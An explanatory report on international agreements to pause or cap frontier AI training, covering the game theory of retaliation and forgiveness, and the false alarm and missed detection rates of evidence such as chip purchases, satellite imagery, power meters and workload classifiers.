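# False alarms, forgiveness and retaliation in agreements to restrain AI

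## Restraint, monitoring and two kinds of mistake

A restraint agreement is a deal in which states limit some part of AI development, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model or by pausing the largest training runs. Governments that sign one cannot see everything that happens in each other's laboratories. They have to judge compliance from satellite images, purchase records, inspections and spying, and they will sometimes judge wrongly.

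Suppose two states, A and B, have both paused their large training runs. Some months later, A's analysts find that B has bought a very large number of AI chips. B may be preparing a secret training run, or it may want the chips to serve existing models to customers or to do safety research. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, that all three uses draw on the same hardware. A must now decide whether to resume training. If it does and B was complying, A will have wrecked a pause that both sides wanted. But if A waits and B was cheating, B may build a lead that A cannot win back.

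The case is imaginary, because no such agreement is in force. The United States and China have taken some steps on AI, but none of those described here limits training. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

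Agreements that would limit it are only proposals so far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out training limits, inspections and restrictions on research, but concedes that the political will for the full version is missing today. Gan's main example is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Such proposals rely on tools, such as meters built into the chips, that nobody has yet developed to the standard a treaty would need, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Because no such agreement is in force, there is no record of AI violations or false accusations to study, and conclusions about forgiveness and retaliation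 have to come from models, analogies with other rivalries and the proposals themselves.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Game theorists would describe the situation of A and B as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Here the players are governments, and each chooses to restrain or to race. The four possible payoffs for a state are temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and the "sucker's payoff" (S). The values below come from Gan's worked example.

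| Payoff | Value | What it means for a pause | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3.2 | The state trains in secret while the other stays paused | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| R | 2.5 | Both keep the pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| P | 1.0 | Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| S | 0.6 | The state stays paused while the other trains | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Survival is worth 1 to each state and strategic control a further 4. The two split that control equally unless one breaks out alone, in which case it takes everything. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each payoff is what the state stands to enjoy, times the chance that it survives to enjoy it, minus the cost. (Readers who go to the original should know that Gan writes C for mutual restraint and R for the race.)

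These inputs are illustrative. Gan states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and a government that thought racing fairly safe would choose different values. The order T > R > P > S makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by racing than by restraining, whether B restrains (3.2 rather than 2.5) or races (1.0 rather than 0.6). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had restrained.

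Gan's game covers a single round of decisions. Suppose instead that the two governments face the same choice in every review period, say every three months, and that the four numbers are a state's payoffs per period. A state that breaks out now has something to lose, because the other side can retaliate in the next period. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for nine tenths of the same payoff today.

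The simplest threat to analyse is grim trigger: restrain until the first alarm, then race for ever. Assume for the moment that every violation shows and nothing else sets off an alarm. A state that keeps the pause for ever earns R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that breaks out earns T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

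δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

A government with δ = 0.9 expects 25 from restraint and 12.2 from breaking out, so it restrains. A government with δ = 0.2, perhaps one that expects to lose power within months, expects 3.1 from restraint and 3.5 from breaking out, so it breaks out. The threshold also depends on beliefs about AI risk. If a race by both sides carried a 20% chance of catastrophe rather than 40%, P would rise to 1.6 and the required δ to 0.44, because a return to racing would be a milder punishment.

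Retaliation can also be temporary. Under tit-for-tat, a state starts with restraint and then copies the last move it saw the other side make, so one violation brings one period of racing in reply. The threat is believable under both rules because P exceeds S, which means that a state does better to race than to hold back once the other side is racing.

Repetition does not guarantee restraint. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the repeated game, so two governments that expect each other to race will both do so. If the game has a known final date, both sides race in the last period because neither has future cooperation to lose. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real governments are unlikely to reason that far back, but a known end date can still cause practical problems. Finke (2026),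 in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that developers who felt sure an agreement would lapse could spend its last stretch preparing for a burst of development.

Finke suggests that retaliation outside the model could mean sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. In a more favourable case, the signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt training by withholding them. Without those keys, Finke expects damage to a violator's reputation to be the main reason to comply. That is a weaker deterrent than the permanent race of grim trigger, so the comfortable margin at δ = 0.9 may be smaller in practice.

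Critics of AI agreements use the prisoner's dilemma to argue that the gain from defecting is so large that no deal would be stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers that verification lowers the expected gain, because a defector whom others can detect will struggle to build a big lead. This answer is sound, but it depends heavily on detection, which can miss real violations or report ones that never happened.

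### What can go wrong with the evidence

An alarm is evidence that a state reads as a violation. A false alarm is an alarm about a partner that complied. For example, A might think B is using its chips for training when B is using them to run a customer service model. The false alarm rate, a, is the probability of a false alarm in one review period. A missed detection is a violation that raises no alarm. For example, B might split a forbidden training run across several undeclared sites, each too small for A's analysts to notice. The missed detection rate is m, and the detection rate, d, is 1 − m.

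The running payoffs give a rough idea of how much a state loses from each kind of mistake. Once a false alarm sets both sides racing, each loses 1.5 per period compared with the pause (2.5 − 1.0). A state that misses a violation loses 1.9 per period while the cheating lasts (2.5 − 0.6), and possibly far more if the cheater's lead turns out to be permanent.

Mistakes also differ in where they happen. In a perception error, the act was compliant but the observer saw a breach, or the reverse. The customer service chips are an example. In an implementation error, the breach occurred but the government did not intend it. Suppose a laboratory in B runs a training job past the agreed cap because an engineer set the limit wrongly, and the ministry learns of it only when A complains. A is right that a breach occurred but may misjudge the motive, and better sensors would not help with that. B knows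 or can find out that it broke the rule, whereas after a perception error it believes it has nothing to explain.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a survey of how imperfect information leads to conflict, does not make this distinction. It uses "misperception" for any imperfect observation of a rival's actions. One of its examples is an Athenian commander who acts more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wanted, which would count as an implementation error in this report.

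### Who else sees the alarm

Their survey is more useful on whether the accused can see the evidence. A public signal is one that both sides observe, such as a joint inspectorate's report sent to both governments. A private signal is one that only one side observes. If A intercepts a message about B's data centres, B does not know that A has it or how A has interpreted it.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how much this can matter with a model in which two players meet repeatedly. Each player is either a normal type, who prefers peace as long as the other side is peaceful, or a bad type, who always acts aggressively, and neither knows which type it faces. In each period, one player moves first and the other receives a signal of that move. The signal can make a peaceful act look aggressive but never makes an aggressive act look peaceful, so the model has false alarms but no missed detections.

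When the signals are public, two normal players end up at peace with probability 1. A player whose peaceful act was misread can see the error, so it understands the hostile reply, does not conclude that the other side is bad, and keeps acting peacefully until a signal is correct. The outcome can be much worse when signals are private. During the pause, for example, A might misread B's chip purchase as a breach and resume training. B, which kept its word and doesn't know what A thinks it saw, believes A has broken the deal. B then resumes training too, which A takes as confirmation of the breach. If misperceptions are so rare that each one counts as strong evidence of bad intent, a single early mistake can put two well-meaning players in permanent conflict.

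They also study players who remember only the most recent encounter. Conflict between these players recurs in cycles, and the share of time they spend in conflict does not shrink to zero even as misperceptions become extremely rare. When errors are rarer, an alarm is stronger evidence of real hostility, so the two sides take longer to try peace again. A more accurate detector would therefore not necessarily make the relationship calmer.

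The theorem does not apply directly to a training pause, because the model's normal players care only about the current period and have no wish to cheat a partner they trust, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the payoff T always gives players a reason to cheat. The mechanism carries over more easily, since a state that cannot see the other's evidence cannot tell retaliation from aggression. Gan's model excludes this difficulty by making every finding truthful and public, and Gan lists false findings and private monitoring among the things that could make cooperation harder.

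### Punishing a partner who did nothing

Suppose an agreement works, with both governments finding that restraint benefits them and neither cheating. The detector still makes mistakes. If A reviews B four times a year, for instance, and each review has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, A has about a 64% chance of at least one alarm within five years. Every alarm is false, because there are no violations to detect. A can work this out, and B knows that A can, so it is unclear why A would ever retaliate.

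Economists met this puzzle when studying cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. The firms cannot see each other's output, only the market price, which falls when someone overproduces but also when demand is weak. They set a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before colluding again. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so the firms return to competition even though they all know that weak demand caused the low price.

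They do so because ignoring alarms would make cheating profitable. Suppose A announces that it will ignore alarms because B has never cheated. B could then train in secret and collect 3.2 per period instead of 2.5 without being punished. A would no longer have grounds for confidence in B, because that confidence depended on the penalty. Both sides therefore accept lower payoffs after a false alarm to keep compliance worthwhile in all the other periods. Once each side expects the other to carry out the punishment, neither gains by staying paused, since a state that stays paused while the other trains gets 0.6 rather than the 1.0 it would get by training too. Green and Porter's formal treatment then addresses how often and for how long the parties need to punish.

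In Green and Porter's model, the sudden price collapses that observers had usually taken as a sign of a failing cartel are part of how a healthy one holds together. By the same logic, a short resumption of training after an alarm could be part of a working AI agreement. The analogy depends on a condition that Green and Porter state explicitly, that all the firms watch the same price and so agree on when a punishment begins and ends. Two governments relying on their own secret intelligence would have no such shared signal.

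The puzzle is also starkest in theory, where each side is certain that the other complies. No real government is that certain about a rival, so an alarm will always shift its beliefs somewhat. How far it should shift them depends on what set off the alarm.

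## Chip purchases, hidden data centres and capability jumps as evidence of a breach

A government that suspects a rival of secretly training AI will usually have only indirect evidence, such as a record of a large chip order, a satellite photograph of an undeclared building, a power meter reading, or a new model that performs much better than the government's analysts expected. All of these also occur when nobody is cheating, and researchers have measured the false alarm rate for only some of them.

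### Chip purchases and stockpiles

Arnold (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling high-end chips. The chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service, but US officials conclude that China is surging ahead and activate plans for sabotage. China may retaliate. Arnold is criticising a deterrence proposal in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, so the response is harsher than resuming training would be. The same misreading could happen just as easily during a pause.

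A real case raised a similar question in 2025, after ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth over $16 billion. Nvidia optimised the H20 for inference, or running a finished model rather than training one. US rules mostly allowed its sale to China but forbade buyers to put it in a "supercomputer" above a set performance. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued that the size of the order was evidence of a breach. To stay under the limit, the three firms would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 in each, although AI companies gain a lot from keeping their chips together.

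The institute's second argument was that Tencent appeared to have already trained a large model on H20s, which the institute calculated would have taken at least four months on a cluster within the limit. Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and four months is slow but possible, so this evidence is only suggestive. Soon after the article came out, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the exports violated the supercomputer rule. But the institute's case rested on what would make economic sense for the buyers and included no direct observation of a supercomputer.

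That reasoning would be weaker in a training pause. The US rule concerned the size of a cluster, and a huge order is some evidence of size. It is much weaker evidence of training, since a huge cluster may be serving customers. The type of chip does not help much either. An order for inference chips would once have been fairly reassuring, but as the Institute for Progress explains, developers now use these chips to generate training data and to carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

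Buyers also stockpile because they fear losing access. US plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the rule came out in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. A restraint agreement could prompt the same behaviour. A state that expects the deal to collapse, or expects export controls to follow, has good reason to buy early. Doing so would not break a promise about training, but its rival would be right to be concerned, because the stockpile would let the state break out of the agreement faster.

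Secrecy is common in the chip trade, although secret purchases look more incriminating than large ones. Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, in violation of US rules. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips within larger contracts. One importer had brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and C4ADS could find only possible ties between its owners and China.

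The total is far larger than those cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Smuggling these chips broke US export controls, but using them need not break a training pause. A smuggled chip can serve customers as well as a legal one, and buyers have to hide these purchases from US officials whatever the chips are for.

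So the useful evidence is about where the chips went and what they are doing. The factory burns a unique identifier into every modern processor. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of identifiers, which would expose any later tampering without revealing the list's contents. Inspectors who found a chip could then check it against the list. The Institute for Progress recommends using a chip's response times to estimate which country it is in. Response times could confirm that B's chips were in the right country, and identifiers could help inspectors at a declared cloud facility confirm that the chips there were the ones B had ordered. Neither check would show that the facility was running a cloud service.

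Nobody appears to have measured how often suspicious chip orders turn out to be innocent. The rate would be hard to interpret because it would depend on how fast lawful demand was growing at the time.

### Undeclared facilities

If B's chips do not turn up at a declared site, A will look for an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI to show how much an outsider can find. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it identified the facilities that house only 15%, or about three million. Failure to locate a chip is therefore not evidence of a breach, since the locations of 85% of chips were not identified. Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, and a wider search would find more.

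Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A bookkeeping error can also produce a gap of that size. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its "Other" category, from which it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the estimated world total. An intelligence agency that made the same mistake about a rival's stock could tell its government that a million chips were missing.

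Knowing who owns the chips does not show who uses them either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning on Epoch's website that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much they use it.

Satellite images work best for finding large data centres. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and sheds heat through tall arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plants. That equipment looks odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW facility typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW facility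 fits inside a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites may fail to detect data centres below about 10 MW. They rely on a classifier by Joshua Clymer, a program for recognising data centres in images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four is a small number, and they acknowledge that the limit rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sample did not test deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceivably hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult.

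Those are missed detections. Koopmanschap and Barten report no rate for false alarms, which is unfortunate because many innocent buildings could be mistaken for a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and say that even telling a data centre from another industrial building may be hard. Electricity records are ambiguous too. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power day and night. At 0.1 MW, the similar sites include millions of ordinary businesses. If an analyst screened 10,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be 100 false alarms, while the true number of secret sites might be one or none.

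A trained imagery analyst, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding sites from scratch. The analyst thinks even very large data centres may look too generic to identify unless someone already knows the location. Once a site is known, images show construction well but reveal little about what happens inside afterwards. They do not show the chips, and cooling equipment gives only rough estimates of power. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch's method produced a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

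The same study shows how a false alarm might begin. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. A rival that trusted the press release would have overestimated the site's progress by months, but the image would have corrected the mistake. At Colossus, aerial photographs helped to establish a real breach, though of local rules rather than a treaty. They showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15, and xAI began to remove the extra ones after complaints. Photographs settled that case because turbines stand outdoors and anyone can count them, but a breach of a limit on training would offer nothing similar to count.

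A would need evidence about what is inside a site to tell a secret AI facility from a warehouse or a mine. That evidence could come from chip delivery records, building permits, utility data, staff testimony, or a visit. A can collect satellite images without anyone's permission, but it usually needs the host's cooperation to get utility records. A state with an innocent building can share such records easily, so a refusal would be somewhat suspicious. It would not prove much, because the state could be protecting a military site or a commercial secret.

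### Power and workload at declared sites

At a declared site, A knows where the chips are but still has to check B's account of what they are doing. A power meter is attractive for this because every computation uses energy and B cannot easily falsify a meter that A controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much such a meter can establish. They write the power that a chip draws as

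P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation costs, and P₀ covers everything else, such as cooling and idling. The meter gives P, but the inspector wants F. Unfortunately r is not a fixed property of the chip. It depends on the kind of arithmetic and on the chip's settings, and on the Nvidia A100 the costliest operations in their tests took about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. One reading is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computing.

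The paper then estimates how much undeclared work could escape notice in the worst case. It measures this work relative to what the machine could do in the same time if it ran only the declared kind of work. For an inspector who has a meter and can confirm the number format of the declared work, the range is 0.41 to 1.16. The lower figure was demonstrated on real hardware. The upper one assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be physically impossible. Even at the lower figure, a normal meter reading could conceal work equal to about two fifths of the machine's capacity.

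The upper bound falls to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity, if inspectors can re-run the declared work on their own hardware, observe the chip's clock speed, and assume that hidden work would resemble ordinary language-model computation on a chip already in use. Nobody can yet deploy a method for observing the clock speed, and the measurements come from a single chip model, so 0.059 is more a target for engineers than a description of what inspectors could do now.

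The test raises an alarm only when the reading is higher than a compliant operator could produce. If inspectors have measured the range of compliant readings correctly, they will almost never accuse an operator who complied, so a high reading would be strong evidence of undeclared work. But they will miss many violations, so a normal reading is only weak evidence of compliance.

Other researchers try to identify what kind of work a chip is doing, and some have published false alarm rates. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models. On runs it had not seen before, the classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. For a single run, a is therefore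 about 0.03 and m about 0.01. Against the most difficult disguised workloads, accuracy dropped to between 43% and 87%. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a treaty would need chips that resist tampering. Users can adjust the alarm threshold, and Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company would.

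Inspectors who use their own probe don't have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tested four ways to disguise training. Their improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%.

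Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the software only on the permitted work. It flags everything else, so inspectors need not guess in advance how somebody might cheat. It flagged 0.6% of five-second windows while the chip was generating text as declared, and 0.1% while the chip was idle. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm only when three windows out of five were flagged. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

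One alarm per 8.8 hours is excellent for a laboratory, but over a three-month review period it would mean about 250 alarms from a single chip, and a large site has tens of thousands of chips. The rate is also uncertain. Nearly all of the 8.8 hours were idle time, and the half hour or so of active declared work produced no alarms, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour. To turn these laboratory numbers into a treaty's false alarm rate for a whole review period, someone would have to decide how many alarms add up to an accusation.

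Kimpson's alarm also means only that the chip did work unlike what the operator had declared, not necessarily that the operator committed a violation. Harmless scientific computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, correctly, because nobody had declared it. Inspectors can also cause alarms if their reference recordings are incomplete. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period. In a separate check, a reference from a few minutes of one day's recording flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. An operator in B who changed the serving software over a weekend might set off hundreds of alarms while complying with every rule on training. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but is not a finding of guilt.

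A monitor with a badly made reference can also fail to raise an alarm while training goes on, so Kimpson advises inspectors to test it from time to time with known training and confirm that it responds.

All of these measurements concern individual chips or small groups of them. A meter for a whole facility would be less intrusive, and training also affects power use at that scale. The chips in a large run compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham modelled such a meter and concluded that it could detect this synchronised training, though less easily than a probe at the chip. The result comes from simulated power traces, and nobody has measured the false alarm rate at a working data centre.

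### Capability jumps

Suppose A's analysts find nothing odd in the trade records, the photographs or the meters, but B releases a model far better than its last one. B may have run a secret training job. Or it may have found a better algorithm, given an old model more computing time per question, or released a model it had trained before the pause began.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. According to Arnold, R1 cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading US models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. If the US and China had been in a training pause, many people in Washington would have taken R1 as proof of a hidden data centre.

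The Institute for Progress found that DeepSeek trained its models largely on chips that Nvidia had sold legally, but that the cluster it used for an earlier model, V3, had probably broken the US rule on supercomputers. Nobody could have worked out either fact from R1's performance. The institute also thinks a technically skilled team inside government could have warned officials about DeepSeek once specialists had noticed its rise. If so, officials were surprised partly because they had not been following the field, and better-informed analysts would raise fewer false alarms of this sort.

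Lawful jumps have since become larger. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). No international agreement limited training in those eight months, so the rise broke none. The same model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so changing how the test was run raised the score by almost 30 points without further training.

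A signal is strong evidence of cheating only if it is much more likely when a state cheats than when it complies. Suppose that a complying state produces a startling model in 40% of review periods and a cheating state does so in 60% (these percentages are invented, since there are no cases to count). A startling model is then only 1.5 times as likely if the state is cheating, so A learns very little from seeing one. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, by contrast, an alarm was about 32 times as likely when the chip was training as when it was not.

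If a pause really stopped large training runs, lawful jumps in capability would presumably become rarer, and a big one would look more suspicious than it does today. How much rarer depends on what the agreement allows. A deal that capped only the largest runs would leave developers free to improve algorithms, fine-tune existing models and use more computing time on each answer. If the deal also restricted research, there would be fewer lawful explanations for a jump, but A might struggle to tell forbidden research from a lucky idea.

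Better algorithms also weaken the link between computing power and capability, which most proposed agreements depend on. A complying state can produce a stronger model with the computing power it is permitted, so A gets more false alarms, and a cheat can reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips, so A also misses more violations. If a model that once needed 10,000 H100-equivalents came to need only 1,000, the site would shrink from about 10 MW to about 1 MW, well below the size at which satellite detection is reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that agreements would have to keep lowering their computing limits, and that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as those limits drop.

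The best way to check a jump is to test whether the declared hardware could have produced the model. Inspectors could re-run parts of the declared training and check when it took place. They could also give the old and new models the same test under the same conditions, which would expose a gain that came only from the test setup. All of this requires B to open its records, and B will worry about revealing the algorithm that innocently explains the jump.

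### Signals with a common cause

Several weak signals add up to strong evidence of a breach only if no single innocent cause would produce them all. Arnold's national cloud programme would bring a huge chip order, new buildings, heavier use of electricity and perhaps better AI services within a year or two. An analyst who treated these as four independent warnings would overstate the evidence.

Evidence of a breach is stronger when it comes from unrelated sources. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. For example, a software update that causes a false reading on a power sensor will not also cause an engineer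 to report a secret project. They treat satellite images as a supplement to these six, and warn that operators could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to keep a secret.

The table sets out the main signals with the checks that would help most.

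| Signal | Innocent causes | Checks that would separate them | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip order or stockpile | Cloud services; fear of future export controls | Chip identifiers and locations; workload at the destination | None measured |
| Smuggled or missing chips | Evasion of export controls for ordinary commercial use; counting errors | Factory records; audit of the database; inspection of recovered chips | None measured; Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling spans 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
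| Undeclared building with heavy cooling or power use | Ordinary data centre, cryptocurrency mine, factory | Utility records, permits, staff testimony, a visit | One small sample: none missed above 10 MW, all four missed below; no false alarm rate reported |
| High power reading at a declared site | Wrong estimate of the honest range; undeclared but permitted work | Re-running the declared work; observing the clock speed | No field false alarm rate; hidden work of 0.41 to 1.16 of capacity may escape notice |
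| Workload alarm at a declared chip | Software update, undeclared scientific work, incomplete reference recordings | Corrected declaration; second sensor; test with known training | False alarms: 3.06% of runs (Rahman and Tajdari); 0.1% to 0.6% of five-second windows (Kimpson) |
| Capability jump | Better algorithm, more computing time per answer, new test setup, model from before the pause | Training records and dates; partial re-run; identical test conditions | None measured |

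## How strong the evidence must be before a state calls it a violation

Most of the signals in that table have no measured error rates, so the calculations from here on use an imaginary detector. Suppose A's analysts combine everything they know about B's computing into a single number at each quarterly review. The number averages 0 if B is complying and 2 if B is training in secret. In both cases it varies randomly around its average, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 4 would be strong evidence of secret training. A reading of 1, halfway between the two averages, is equally likely in either case, so A learns nothing from it.

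A then chooses an alarm threshold and treats any reading above it as a violation by B.

| Setting | Threshold | False alarm rate (a) | Detection rate (d) | Likelihood ratio (d/a) | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 5.3 | 19 months |
| Middle | 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 13 | 5 years |
| Strict | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 37 | 25 years |

Moving from the lax setting to the strict one eliminates 15 out of 16 false alarms, but A then misses 63% of violations instead of 16%. Because the two bell curves overlap, part of the compliance curve always lies above the threshold and part of the violation curve below it. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse.

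To reduce both false alarms and missed violations, A needs better evidence. If it averaged two independent readings of the same quality, the noise would shrink, but the average readings with and without a violation would still be 2 apart. A could then keep its false alarm rate at 1% and catch 69% of violations rather than 37%.

In 1979 Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, described a scale on which American intelligence agencies rated verification by its detection rate alone, with 90% or more counting as "high confidence". O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that a government could get a perfect score on such a scale by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence.

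### From an alarm to a probability of guilt

At the strict setting, an alarm has only a 1% chance of occurring when B complies. The probability that B is guilty after an alarm also depends on how often B cheats, so the 1% figure does not by itself mean that B is 99% likely to be guilty. Suppose A thought, before looking at the detector, that B had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of cheating in any one review period, or about 8% over a year. In 1,000 reviews, A would expect 20 violations and 980 periods of compliance.

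| Setting | True alarms per 1,000 reviews | False alarms per 1,000 reviews | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 17 | 155 | 10% |
| Middle | 13 | 49 | 21% |
| Strict | 7 | 10 | 43% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answers. The odds of guilt after an alarm equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. At the strict setting, the odds are (0.02/0.98) × 37 ≈ 0.76, a probability of 43%, so even a strict alarm is more likely to be false than true. A review that raises no alarm at that setting is weak evidence of innocence, because it lowers the chance of guilt only from 2% to 1.3%.

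The conclusion depends heavily on how likely the official thought cheating was before the alarm. An official who thought B had a 20% chance of cheating would be about 90% sure of it after the same strict alarm. O'Neill argues that two groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either being irrational. O'Neill's example is the argument in Washington over Soviet compliance. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association, which favoured arms control, answered each one. O'Neill counted six disagreements that were purely about the facts.

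These percentages are averages over all the readings that would set off an alarm, and A can do better by looking at the reading itself. For this detector, a reading of x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely under a violation as under compliance. A reading that only just crosses the strict threshold implies a 22% chance of a violation, while a reading of 4 implies 89%. A reading that only just crosses the lax threshold implies 2%, which was A's estimate before the reading, so at the lax setting A would sometimes treat B as a violator with no evidence from the detector.

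A real agency would also watch many indicators at once, such as chip orders, power use and new buildings. Suppose it watches 20, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, and treats any one alarm as a violation. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a review is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. That is a higher false alarm rate than the lax setting gives, even though each indicator is held to the strict setting's standard. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 55%.

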